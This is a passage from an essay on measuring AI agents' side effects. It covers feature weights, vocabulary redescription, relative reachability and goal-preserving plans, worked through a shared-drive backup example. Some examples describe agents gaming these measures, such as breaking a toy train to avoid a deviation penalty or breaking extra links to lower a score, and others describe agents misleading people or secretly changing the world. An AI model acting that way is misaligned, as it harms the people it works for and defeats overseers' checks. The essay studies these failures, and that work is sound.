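These predictions concern access to data, but the same approach could assign each change to a drive a zero weight or a lock. An accuracy of 85% would be good enough for calendar entries but not for the only backup. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake the model makes.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how bad a side effect is, which weighting requires. Anand and Saisubramanian let their robot choose among several kinds of feedback, including approval, correction, demonstration and the direction of a person's gaze. If the person only disapproves of an action, the robot records it as severe, with a penalty of 10. An assistant trained this way would give a broken link and a deleted backup the same weight, which reduces the measure to a count of side effects again. The robot can distinguish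 mild from severe only when the person also labels the severity. Even then, the researchers fixed the penalties at 5 and 10, so two mild side effects always equal one severe one.

In their simulations, corrections reduced side effects with the least feedback, but they require someone to watch the robot constantly. Choosing the kind of feedback case by case did as well as or better than the alternatives they tested. Most of the feedback was simulated, and they assumed it was immediate and accurate. Saisubramanian and colleagues list delay and bias among the main difficulties with feedback from real people.

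Telling language-model agents about the consequences of their actions can work better than a penalty. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compared an explicit penalty for harmful favours with automatic reports of the errors that earlier edits had caused. The agents received requests for favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team.

| Condition | Favours granted | Trap favours that did harm |
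|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% |
| Side-effect penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% |
| Report listing the edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% |
| Report identifying the code at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% |

The penalty nearly halved the harm but made the agents less helpful. The more precise report reduced harm further, and the agents granted more favours because they found safer ways to carry them out.

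Finally, an agent can infer which features matter to people from the way they have left things. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a room where people live is already arranged roughly as they like it. Their algorithm simulates how a person would have behaved under different weights for the room's features, then selects the weights that make the room's present state most likely. If someone has crossed the room many times and the vase in the middle is intact, that person probably cares about the vase.

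Weighting features can tell the agent which changes don't matter. In one test, a toy train runs round a track. An agent penalized for any deviation from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep its position from changing. The algorithm of Shah and colleagues gave no weight to the train's position and a negative weight to a broken train, so the agent left the train running.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any path the person would have taken. An intact vase then didn't show that the person cared about it, so the algorithm gave it a weight near zero and the robot walked through it. A robot with the plain deviation penalty avoided the vase, because that penalty covered every feature from the start. An office drive has many files like that vase, such as backups that nobody has opened in years. An assistant that learns its weights should start with a high weight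 for every feature it knows nothing about, and lower that weight only when it has evidence that changing the feature is harmless.

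## Describing the same states in another vocabulary

Each weight applies to a feature, so setting weights requires first accepting a list of features. Counting and inclusion depend on that list too. Under the redescription test, a ranking should stay the same when the states are translated one to one into a different vocabulary.

### Sentences and features

Two descriptions of a room can differ because they use different sentences about the same features, or because they use different features. Comparing states instead of sentences removes the first kind of difference. Dalal's principle of the "irrelevance of syntax" requires that logically equivalent databases, revised by logically equivalent information, give equivalent results. Any method defined on states satisfies this principle, because equivalent sentences are true in the same states.

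Winslett shows how Ginsberg and Smith's sentence-based method goes wrong without this principle. When Tyro moves the television to duct 1 while the newspaper is on duct 2, either the room becomes stuffy or the newspaper comes off its duct. The method allows both results if the database explicitly states "not stuffy". If that fact is only implied by the objects' positions, the method allows only the stuffy room, because moving the newspaper no longer preserves any stated sentence. Winslett's method allows both results in both cases.

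Winslett's method still depends on the choice of features. Winslett listed this as one of three potential weaknesses but thought it unlikely to matter much in practice.

In the folder example, changing one feature is enough to make the choice of vocabulary matter. We can replace "link 1 works" with "match", which is true when link 1 works if and only if a backup exists. This loses no information, since the backup's status and "match" together determine whether link 1 works. "Match" is true in the intended state, false in Y, where the link works but the backup is gone, and true in Z, where both are gone.

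| Outcome | Change set, original vocabulary | Change set, with "match" |
|---|---|---|
| X | link 1, link 2, link 3 | match, link 2, link 3 |
| Y | backup | backup, match |
| Z | backup, link 1 | backup |

Inclusion now ranks Z closer to intent than Y, although Z has all of Y's faults plus a dead link. Any positive weights on the new features give the same ranking. An assistant that had deleted the backup could improve its score by also breaking link 1.

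Few people would choose to record "match", which gives Winslett's view some support, but software often records whether two things agree. Suppose a synchronisation tool tracks whether a file's original exists and whether the original and its copy are in sync, meaning both present or both missing. Deleting only the original changes both features, while deleting both files changes only the first, so counting changed features rates the greater loss as the smaller change.

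### Miller's weather

Philosophers of science faced the same problem when they tried to define how close a false theory is to the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* explains, Karl Popper wanted a series of false theories to count as progress, which requires some of them to be closer to the truth than others. His own definition failed because it made no false theory closer to the truth than any other. Pavel Tichý, one of the two philosophers who proved this, proposed a measure based on likeness between states. For theories that describe a state completely, this measure amounts to counting errors, with the truth as the reference state.

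David Miller, who had proved the same result independently, objected to Tichý's measure with an example about the weather. Suppose the truth is that it is hot, rainy and windy. Miller defines two new conditions:

- Minnesotan: hot if and only if rainy
- Arizonan: hot if and only if windy

"Hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" describe the same eight states as "hot", "rainy" and "windy". The truth becomes "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan".

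| Theory | In the original vocabulary | Errors | In the new vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| B | Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| C | Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Theory A goes from best in the original vocabulary to worst in the new one. Comparing the change sets by inclusion doesn't prevent this, because the inclusion order also reverses. In the original vocabulary, the change sets grow from {hot} for A to {hot, rainy} for B and all three features for C. In the new vocabulary, they grow from {hot} for C to {hot, Arizonan} for B and all three features for A. Because each set is contained in the next, no positive weights on the new features can restore the original order.

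The definitions also work in reverse, so "rainy" means "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and "windy" means "hot if and only if Arizonan". Someone who grew up with the other vocabulary would find ours as artificial as we might find "Minnesotan", and there is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary.

A penalty assigned to each whole state can be kept when the vocabulary changes. To keep the original error counts, we can give the change set {hot} a penalty of 3, {hot, Arizonan} a penalty of 2, and all three features together a penalty of 1. The larger sets then get smaller penalties, which is possible with a set function but not with a sum of positive weights. The problem arises when someone derives new penalties from the new list of features.

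*Causality, Modality and Explanation*, a 2008 paper, draws the general conclusion that, with a suitable choice of basic terms, one can make a preference for minimal change give any result one likes. It also points out that David Lewis, whose theory of causation relies on closeness between possible worlds, takes that closeness as given without saying how to work it out.

### The only measure that survives every redescription

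The laws of physics hold in any coordinate system. We could similarly require that a measure's ranking not depend on the vocabulary used to describe the states, but this would rule out almost every measure.

Three features give eight states, and a vocabulary assigns each state its own row of three truth values. Any other one-to-one assignment of rows to states also defines a vocabulary. The new vocabulary's first feature is true in exactly those states whose new row begins with "true", and a formula in the old features can define it. There are therefore 8! = 40,320 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing.

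Suppose a rule compares outcomes with a reference state r using only their rows of truth values, and its ranking stays the same under every relabelling. Take two outcomes p and q, both different from r.

1. Assume that the rule ranks p closer to r than q.
2. Swap the rows of p and q, and leave every other row alone.
3. The rule now finds p's old row on q, so it ranks q closer than p.
4. The ranking has changed, which contradicts the assumption that it survives every relabelling.

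So the rule cannot rank one outcome as closer to r than another when neither is r itself. If it assigns numerical distances, all outcomes other than r must be equally far from r. If it also puts r at zero and the others above zero, it is the exact-match measure, which gives every state except r a score of 1, apart from the choice of unit.

The same argument works for any set of two or more features. In *Translation Invariance and Miller's Weather Example* (2017), Paris and Vencovska extend Miller's example to languages with predicates and relations, and work out exactly which rearrangements translation can produce in those languages.

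Under the exact-match measure, all 127 unintended states of the shared drive score 1, including X, Y and Z. The measure passes the gaming test on those three only because it gives every failure the same score. Once the assistant has broken one link, also deleting the backup does not change the score.

Belief revision has a counterpart, an operator Dalal calls trivial, which discards all the old knowledge when new information contradicts it. A clerk who held a belief about each of the seven features and then learned that link 1 was dead would have no opinion left about the other six. Yet this operator satisfies the same seven Gärdenfors postulates as Dalal's own.

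Very few relabellings of the states preserve the number of features that differ between every pair of states. With three features, only 48 do, or one in 840. These relabellings reorder the features in any of 6 ways and swap "true" and "false" for any of them, in 8 combinations. If only the counts from a single reference state must be preserved, 288 relabellings qualify, because the reference state can be relabelled as any of the 8 states, the three states one change away can be rearranged in 6 ways, and so can the three states two changes away. Only the original 48 preserve inclusion among the sets of features changed from a single reference state. With seven features, 645,120 relabellings preserve all the counts, out of about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵.

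Dalal asked for a limited kind of invariance as one form of fairness: the result should not depend on arbitrary choices of name. Swapping the names "link 1" and "the backup" throughout does not change a count. But renaming only reorders the features, so an operator can be fair in this sense and still fail the redescription test.

### Counting every property at once

Perhaps one could avoid choosing features by counting all of them. With eight states, every set of states is a property that some formula defines, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. They include "hot", "Minnesotan" and "hot or windy", as well as two trivial properties, one true in every state and one true in none.

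For any two different states, a property can be true of both, of neither, of only the first or of only the second. Each case covers 64 properties, because each of the other six states can have the property or lack it, which gives 2⁶ combinations. The two states differ on the properties in the last two cases, which total 64 + 64 = 128. The true weather therefore differs from theory A on 128 properties, and from theory C on the same number.

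Satosi Watanabe derived this result, known as the ugly duckling theorem, in 1969. The name comes from the fact that, by this standard, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. The folder's states have 2¹²⁸ possible properties, and any two different states differ on exactly half of them. Counting differences across every property is therefore equivalent to the exact-match measure, apart from scale.

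To distinguish some pairs from others, one has to give some properties more weight. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes giving more weight to properties that shorter programs can generate. This favours simple properties, but program length depends on the programming language. If a language has "Minnesotan" built in but not "rainy", the program for "rainy" may be longer. A short program also doesn't make a property important to anyone. "The backup exists" and "link 1 works" are about equally simple, even if someone cares much more about the backup.

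### Better and worse vocabularies

Some philosophers reply to Miller that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" name genuine properties but "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" do not. David Armstrong holds that science has to find out which properties are genuine, and that our best guess is the ones named by the basic terms of our best fundamental physics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the objection that we could then never estimate how close a theory is to the truth, because we don't know which features to count. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. If "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are the right features, theory A must be closer to the truth than B, since the two disagree only about the rain and A is right about it. If "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are the right ones, B may be closer. The encyclopedia's reply is that we can also have evidence about which features are genuine, such as evidence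 about whether they enter into causal relations. We can then give each candidate vocabulary a probability and average the distances.

Averaging helps only if the evidence makes some vocabularies more likely than others. If all 40,320 relabellings were equally likely, every state other than the truth would be at the same average distance from it, 12/7 errors.

For a shared drive, a causal criterion for choosing features is more useful than fundamental physics. An office could choose features that ordinary commands change one at a time. Deleting the backup changes one feature in the original vocabulary but two in the vocabulary with "match". In fundamental physics, deleting the backup and editing the calendar are both changes in the electrical or magnetic state of some hardware, and the number of those changes has little to do with what the owner loses.

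For scoring an agent, one can also choose features whose harms add up. Suppose the owner counts a lost backup as 10 and a dead link as 1. In the original vocabulary, those two weights are enough to score any combination of the two losses. With "match", they are not:

| What happened | Harm | Change set with "match" |
|---|---|---|
| Link 1 dead | 1 | match |
| Backup lost and link 1 dead (Z) | 11 | backup |
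| Backup lost (Y) | 10 | backup, match |

The first two rows set the weights at 1 for "match" and 11 for the backup, which would give Y a score of 12. Lowering that to 10 requires an extra term of −2 for the pair. The original vocabulary is better for this owner because it doesn't need this correction.

This criterion has limits. With two identical backups, even the natural features must include a term for the pair. Applying the criterion also requires knowing something about the harms before choosing the features, so choosing the vocabulary is already part of saying what the user wants.

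### Distances relative to concepts

Tichý's more radical reply was to deny that Miller's two vocabularies describe the same states. In the encyclopedia's version, a state's identity depends partly on its neighbours. "Hot, rainy and windy" and theory A are neighbours in the original vocabulary because they differ on one feature. Their supposed translations into the new vocabulary differ on all three features, so they are not neighbours. If both translations were exact, the same two states would be both neighbours and not neighbours, so at least one translation must fail.

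Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller's Translation Invariance Demand)*, defends a version of this reply but concedes that it can be hard to believe, since the same raindrops fall under either description. Raclavský answers that we always measure a theory's distance from the world as we grasp it through some set of concepts, never from the raw material world. On this view, distance is relative to those concepts, and no set is privileged.

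Raclavský compares this to two people who stand side by side and measure the distance to an object, one in metres and the other in yards. They would convert their estimates to the same unit before comparing them, and nobody would demand that the original numbers match.

The analogy supports part of the argument. Comparing Y's score in one vocabulary with Z's score in another would be a mistake, and an office can avoid it by fixing one vocabulary before the assistant starts work. But Miller's translation reverses the order of the distances, and a change of unit, such as from metres to yards, can't do that because it multiplies every distance by the same factor.

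The encyclopedia describes a related problem. Two groups of researchers could look at the same weather and draw corresponding conclusions, each in its own vocabulary, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other very far from it. The encyclopedia suggests that anyone who believes in scientific progress will probably have to say that some sets of concepts really are better than others.

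An office has even less reason to accept this kind of relativity. Two auditors with the same logs could disagree about whether Y or Z was closer to intent, and each would be right relative to their own features. But Z leaves the owner with one more dead link than Y, whichever vocabulary the auditors use.

### What a change leaves possible

One can also compare states by what can still happen from them. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't require predefined features, and considered methods that rely on them promising but not general. Their measure starts from the *reachability* of a state y from a state x:

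R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve,

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1. If γ is below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. If γ is exactly 1 and actions have certain results, R is 1 when the agent can get to y at all and 0 when it can't.

*Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states. For an outcome o, a reference state r and a set S of states,

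d(o; r) = (1/|S|) × the sum over all x in S of max(R(r; x) − R(o; x), 0).

The "max" means that states which have become easier to reach don't make up for states which have become harder to reach.

In these terms, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline is 1 − R(o; r). Krakovna and colleagues also tried this simpler measure in the sushi environment. It has the same fault as the exact-match measure, because an agent that can't get back incurs the same penalty whether it has broken one vase or a hundred.

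One test of both measures used a grid where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but leaves it stuck in a corner, while pushing it right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. The agent can't exactly undo either push, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. The simpler measure therefore penalized both pushes equally, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalized that push more because it put more states out of reach, so the agent pushed the box right.

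In the folder example, suppose the assistant can change any feature in either direction, except that it cannot restore a deleted backup. With γ = 1, it can reach all 128 states from both the intended state and X, because it can repair the links in X, so X scores 0. From Y and Z it can reach only the 64 states without a backup, so both score 64/128 = 0.5.

The formula for relative reachability doesn't mention features. Relabelling the states changes their names but not which states lead to which, so every term in the sum keeps its value. This doesn't contradict the invariance result, which covers rules that use only truth values, because relative reachability also uses information about what the agent can do.

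| Measure | Original vocabulary | With "match" |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Y 1, Z 2, X 3 | Z 1, Y 2, X 3 |
| Weights (backup 10, others 1) | X 3, Y 10, Z 11 | X 3, Z 10, Y 11 |
| Exact match | All 1 | All 1 |
| Relative reachability (γ = 1) | X 0, Y and Z 0.5 | X 0, Y and Z 0.5 |

Relative reachability is the only measure in the table that both passes the redescription test and ranks X first without weights. It doesn't distinguish Y from Z, because the assistant can repair link 1. Adding a discount doesn't separate them either. With γ = 0.99 and one step for each change, X scores about 0.007, and Y and Z both score about 0.485.

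The measure works here because the worst loss happens to be the irreversible one. If the assistant also couldn't recover the original wording of the calendar entry, rewriting the entry would put half of the 128 states out of reach and score 0.5, the same as deleting the backup. Doing both would leave 32 states within reach and score 0.75, so deleting the backup after rewriting the entry would add only 0.25 to the score.

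Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value access to some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Relabelling the states doesn't change these weights, because each weight belongs to a state, but 128 weights are harder to supply than seven.

The measure is also hard to compute. The exact version compares reachability between all pairs of states, which the researchers consider impractical for anything more complex than their small grids. They suggest using a set of representative states instead. Somebody then has to choose those states, and that choice can favour one kind of loss over another, much as a choice of features can.

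### Keeping other agents' goals within reach

Relative reachability, as defined here, covers only what the agent itself can still do. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still reach the object, but shorter agents can't. Their *goal-preserving* plans protect what others may want to do next. The designer lists pairs of a goal g and an agent i who might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight w(g, i). A plan's score is

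the sum of w(g, i) over all listed pairs for which agent i can no longer achieve g.

A goal-preserving plan is one with the lowest possible score. In the wildlife problem, the list has three entries: the beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, its oil blocks all three goals, for a score of 3. If it cleans three well-chosen cells, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, so only the wood is blocked and the score is 1. According to Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, the truck would have to clean four cells to keep all three goals possible.

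The plan with the fewest side effects had still blocked all three. In the other 11 test problems, Klassen and McIlraith's goal-preserving plans blocked none of the listed goals. Finding these plans took much longer than ordinary planning. In one floortile problem, it took nearly 100 seconds, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan. The results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the planner received the same list of goals that the researchers used to score its plans.

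These scores pass the redescription test for the same reason as relative reachability. A goal is a set of states, and "the raccoon is at the fountain" describes the same set in any vocabulary that covers the same states. But the score depends heavily on what the list contains. Klassen and McIlraith also define *policy-preserving* plans, which protect the particular ways other agents already intend to reach their goals. In the wildlife problem, the cleaning plan that scores 1 on goals scores 2 on this measure, because the raccoon has to take a different path to the fountain.

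In the folder example, the choice between goals and existing plans reverses the result. Suppose a colleague may want to open the folder through each of the three links, the owner may want to restore an earlier version from the backup, and every entry has a weight of 1.

| What the list protects | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals (the colleague may repair a link first) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Existing plans (the colleague just clicks the link) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

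A measure that protects goals ranks X first. A measure that protects existing plans gives the same scores as counting changed features, and ranks the deleted backup ahead of the three dead links.

The weights can represent how important each goal is or how likely someone is to pursue it next. With probabilities as weights, a goal-preserving plan minimises the chance of blocking whoever acts next. This makes sense for a shared kitchen, but less so for a backup. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the owner will need the backup next, keeping it gets a weight of 0.01, however much depends on it. The method also covers only one goal after the agent has finished, so it can miss harm to a longer series of tasks. Klassen and McIlraith warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list might disrupt the environment more and block goals that nobody listed.

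Every method in this section starts from a fixed set of states, so none can detect a loss that no feature records, such as a colleague's emptied inbox. A one-to-one translation can't reveal the loss either, because recording it requires a vocabulary with more features.

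## Splitting, merging and omitting features

A one-to-one redescription keeps every distinction between states. Designers can also split a feature into parts, merge several features into one, add a feature that the others already determine, or leave something out. These changes affect how many distinctions a vocabulary makes or how many features it uses for each. In the cases below, the assistant's actions and the resulting harms are the same as before in X (three dead links), Y (the backup deleted) and Z (the backup deleted and one link dead), so the right order is still X, Y, Z.

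### Splitting the backup into files

Suppose the backup contains 12 files and the vocabulary has a separate feature for each. Deleting the backup now changes 12 features, so Y's count rises from 1 to 12 and Z's from 2 to 13, while X's stays at 3. The count now gives the right order, but only because the backup has enough files. With three files, X and Y would tie.

Splitting a feature into 12 parts that change together has the same effect on the count as giving it a weight of 12. Whoever writes the vocabulary therefore sets weights for the count, perhaps without noticing. If a programmer records the calendar entry's title, date, time, place and ten guests as separate features, rewriting the whole entry counts as 14 changes, more than losing all 12 files.

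Inclusion gives the same ranking as before if the files always disappear together, because Y's 12 changes are all among Z's 13. If files can go missing one at a time, inclusion can fail to rank outcomes that it ranked before. Suppose files 1 to 6 are lost in one outcome, while in another file 7 is lost and link 1 is broken. With a single feature, "the backup is complete", the change sets are {backup} and {backup, link 1}, so the first outcome is closer. With a feature for each file, neither set contains the other, so inclusion doesn't rank them. The original ranking was hard to justify, since six files were lost in the first outcome and only one in the second.

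This kind of split can remove an inclusion ranking, or create one between two outcomes that used to tie, but it never reverses one. If the reference state has every file, "the backup is complete" changes exactly when at least one file goes missing. So if one outcome's change set lies inside another's in the fine vocabulary, it can't be the larger of the two in the coarse vocabulary.

Weighting still works after the backup is split into 12 files if the files share its old weight of 10, at about 0.83 each. If each file gets the full 10 instead, Y scores 120, and the assistant would break 119 links to save the backup. A priority ordering needs no adjustment as long as every file keeps the backup's rank.

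Sharing the weight assumes that losing part of the backup does only part of the harm of losing all of it, which is reasonable for 12 separate documents. But some backup programs split one compressed archive into several volumes, and a single missing volume can make the rest unreadable. Losing that volume would then be as bad as losing the whole backup, yet it would score 0.83, less than one dead link. For such an archive, the single feature "the backup is complete" is better.

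### Merging the links

If one feature, "all links work", replaces the three link features, the change sets become {links} for X, {backup} for Y and {backup, links} for Z. X and Y tie with one change each. X and Z could not be compared by inclusion before, but X's set is now a subset of Z's. X therefore ranks closer than Z, although X broke three links and Z broke one.

That new ranking happens to be right, because Z also lost the backup. But inclusion would also rank X ahead of an outcome that broke link 1 and reworded the calendar entry, and most owners would prefer that outcome to three dead links. In the original vocabulary, an inclusion ranking holds for every choice of positive weights. After the merger, it holds only for weights under which one dead link counts the same as three.

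No weight for the merged feature fits every case. A weight of 3 raises Z's score from 11 to 13, and a weight of 1 lowers X's from 3 to 1. The three outcomes are in the right order with either weight, but once the assistant has broken one link, it can break the other two without changing its score under any of the measures.

A program can always work out "all links work" from separate features for the three links, but it can't recover those features from the merged one. It is therefore safer to record the features separately and combine them when scoring.

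### Adding a feature that the others determine

Suppose two features, a and b, are both true in the reference state, and two outcomes have the change sets {a} and {a, b}. If we add a third feature d, "a and b agree", then d changes in the first outcome, where a is false and b is true, but not in the second, where both are false.

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Count | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
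| Without d | {a} | {a, b} | 1 and 2 | First is closer |
| With d | {a, d} | {a, b} | 2 and 2 | No ranking |

Adding d doesn't change the possible states, because it adds no information. If a is the backup and b is link 1, the two outcomes are Y and Z, and d is the feature "match", now recorded alongside link 1 instead of replacing it. With weights, Y scores 10 plus the weight of "match" and Z scores 11, so Y still scores lower than Z only if "match" weighs less than a link.

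Some defined features can be added without removing any ranking by inclusion. For example, "the backup exists and link 1 works" becomes false at the first fault and stays false however much else breaks. Adding "match" can remove a ranking because a second fault restores its original value. The same happens in Winslett's living room example, where moving the television clears a duct and a newspaper landing there blocks it again.

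A similar problem arises in judgment aggregation, which combines several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. If two people both accept p but disagree about q, they must also disagree about "p and q". The Hamming distance counts two disagreements, although the second follows from the first. Duddy and Piggins (2012) proposed an alternative in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*.

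In one of their examples, this changes the collective verdict of seven people. Two accept both p and q, two accept only p, and three accept only q. Accepting only q minimizes the total Hamming distance from everyone's judgments, while accepting both minimizes the total distance under the new measure.

Duddy and Piggins join two consistent sets of judgments if no other consistent set lies between them. A set lies between two others if it agrees with at least one of them on every question. The distance between two sets is the number of joins on the shortest path connecting them. This measure reduces the disagreement about q from 2 to 1, but it works less well for "p and q agree". Any two of the four consistent sets then share exactly one judgment, which no third set shares, so every pair is one step apart. For the backup, link 1 and "match", the measure therefore becomes the exact-match measure,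 and Y and Z tie.

An older remedy is to count only some features. *Frames in the space of situations* (1992) restricts general statements about change to the features in a chosen "frame". The planning format in Helmert's *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks* (2009) likewise leaves derived features, such as stuffiness in Winslett's living room, out of the state. No command sets "match" directly, so this remedy would remove it from the change set and restore the original order.

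Some defined features are worth keeping, though. In the example of the two identical backups, the penalty should be 1 for losing one and 10 for losing both. Giving each backup a weight of 1 and the defined feature "at least one backup exists" a weight of 8 produces those penalties. The same feature would work for three copies. Defined features are useful when someone has deliberately chosen them and their weights, but the count gives each of them a weight of 1.

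### Leaving the backup out

If the vocabulary has no feature for the backup, Y's change set is empty, so Y is the same state as the intended outcome. Z's change set is {link 1}, and X's still contains all three links. Each set is contained in the next, so inclusion now ranks all three outcomes and puts X, the least harmful, last. Any choice of positive weights gives the same ranking. The exact-match measure and relative reachability also give Y a perfect score.

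The table shows all four operations. The backup weighs 10 in total, each link weighs 1, the merged links weigh 3, and "match" weighs 1.

| Vocabulary | Count | Inclusion | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Y 1, Z 2, X 3 | Y closer than Z | X 3, Y 10, Z 11 |
| Backup split into 12 files | X 3, Y 12, Z 13 | Y closer than Z | X 3, Y 10, Z 11 |
| Links merged | X and Y 1, Z 2 | X and Y closer than Z | X 3, Y 10, Z 13 |
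| "Match" added | Y and Z 2, X 4 | No ranking | X 4, Y and Z 11 |
| Backup omitted | Y 0, Z 1, X 3 | Y, then Z, then X | Y 0, Z 1, X 3 |

With weights, X ranks first in every row except the last. Someone has to adjust the weights whenever the vocabulary changes, but no adjustment can make up for a missing feature.

### Moving an object counts twice

Planning programs usually describe locations as Winslett does, so every move changes two features. If the goal is to move a parcel from A to B, then under Klassen and McIlraith's definition the change to "at B" is exempt, but the change to "at A" is still a side effect, although no plan can avoid it. Pozanco and colleagues' better delivery plan also has two side effects under this definition, even though it brings the truck home and moves only the packages named in the goal.

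The doubling doesn't affect the ranking when every change is a move, but it matters when moves are compared with changes to ordinary facts, because moving a chair counts as 2 and breaking a vase counts as 1.

Deletion causes a worse problem. Suppose the assistant has to clear an old report off a full drive. If it moves the report to drive B, the change set is {on the full drive, on drive B}. If it deletes the report, the change set is only {on the full drive}. The first set contains the second, so deletion counts as the smaller change whatever positive weights the features have. Adding the feature "the report exists" fixes this, because deletion then changes a feature that moving does not, and a heavy enough weight on that feature makes moving the smaller change.

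Helmert's translation offers another remedy. It finds groups of features of which only one can be true at a time and replaces each group with a single variable. In Helmert's example, which has three cars, a train and two parcels, this gives one variable per object.

| | One feature per position | One variable per object |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the description | 35 features | 6 variables |
| Combinations it allows | about 34 billion | 11,616 |
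| Changes when a parcel moves | 2 | 1 |

Each parcel's variable has 11 values, for seven places and four vehicles. The 11,616 combinations of values are exactly the states that can occur. Helmert developed the translation to help planning programs, but it also removes the double counting if one counts changed variables. The two delivery plans then score 3 and 2 instead of 6 and 4. Pozanco and colleagues ran their experiments on Fast Downward, the planner for which Helmert developed the translation, but they defined disruption in terms of the true-or-false features, so each move still counted twice.

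If the location variable can also take the value "nowhere", deleting the report and moving it both count as a change of 1. Tying them is better than ranking them in the wrong order, but someone still has to specify that "nowhere" is worse than drive B. A move to the next desk also counts the same as a move to another city.

### Cutting a quantity into features

Free disk space is a number, so describing it with true-or-false features requires cutoffs. A designer could use one threshold, such as "at least 20% of the drive is free", or a series of thresholds at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The designer could also divide the scale into ten bands, such as "between 20% and 30%", with one feature for each. The same change in free space can alter very different numbers of features under these three schemes.

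| Free space, before and after | One threshold | Nine thresholds | Ten bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 81% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% to 25% | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 21% to 19% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 21% to 2% | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a single threshold for free space, an assistant can fill 60% of the drive without a penalty, while a drop from 21% to 19% free on a colleague's drive counts as a change. Once free space is below the threshold, using up the rest adds nothing to the score. Bands have the same flaw as locations, because any move from one band to another changes two features.

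A series of thresholds is the best of the three options, because the count of changed features grows with the size of the change. Comparing changes by inclusion also works, since a fall from 85% to 55% crosses only thresholds that a fall to 25% also crosses, and fewer of them. But using nine features for disk space gives it a lot of influence on the count. A fall from 85% to 25% counts as 6, while the backup counts as 1, so the nine thresholds should share one fixed weight.

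People who set goals may not know where the cutoffs for features are. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) gives the example of a user who doesn't know how small an object has to be for the feature "small" to apply.

Planning languages can also store the number itself, so that the score is the amount of change multiplied by a weight per unit. This avoids the cutoffs, but the weight has to change with the unit, because a loss of 1 gigabyte is also a loss of 1,000 megabytes. Someone also has to decide how many lost gigabytes are as bad as one dead link.

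### A fixed weight for each group

More generally, the designer can give each group of related features a fixed total weight, however many features it contains. Sharing a weight among thresholds or files is an example of this. It is hard to decide how large a penalty to apply when only some of the features in a group change.

One rule makes the penalty proportional to the number of changed features. This suits a backup of separate documents, but it fails for locations. If the position of one of Helmert's parcels has a total weight of 1, a move changes 2 of its 11 features and incurs a penalty of 0.18. Adding another possible position to the vocabulary would lower the penalty for every move, even though the parcel would travel just as far.

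The other rule counts a group's full weight as soon as anything in the group changes. Each move then adds 1 to the measured change, as it should, but losing one document adds as much as losing all 12. A designer therefore has to choose a rule for each group, counting proportionally where changes to the parts do separate harm and counting the full weight where the parts are alternatives or useless without each other.

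A designer can split and merge groups too. If the designer divides the links into internal and external ones and gives each new group the old weight, links matter twice as much as before. Still, an owner can check the weights of a dozen groups, but not those of thousands of features.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

None of these remedies helps with omitted features, and some omissions are likely in any real setting. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) calls incomplete models inevitable. In an earlier article, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes pedestrians. The car is minimising travel time, and its model doesn't represent splashing as undesirable. They point out that an agent's states may include only the features relevant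 to its task, and that methods based on deviation from a baseline depend heavily on those states.

A robot can notice a change without recognising it as a side effect. For example, it may observe the scratch it made on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Setting a weight on the scratch solves that problem, but only if the vocabulary has a feature for it.

One response, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping, is to change the surroundings instead of the vocabulary. The agent carries on with its task, unaware of its side effects, while a person makes small changes to the environment to limit them. The folder's owner could make the backup read-only, which would protect it even from an assistant with no feature for backups. But this works only if someone foresees the harm and can prevent it.

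The planner could also propose several different plans and let the user choose one. Klassen and colleagues note that users who know about effects missing from the model may be able to avoid them this way, though choosing may take more effort than people can spare.

### Changes to what people believe

Vocabularies for physical tasks usually leave out what people know and believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. An agent can create a false belief by misinforming someone, by doing something that people misinterpret, or by secretly changing the world so that a true belief becomes false. It can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving things to places they don't know about. True beliefs can also do harm, as when someone learns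 about their surprise party, or goes to a shopping centre because they know it is open but not that it is unsafe.

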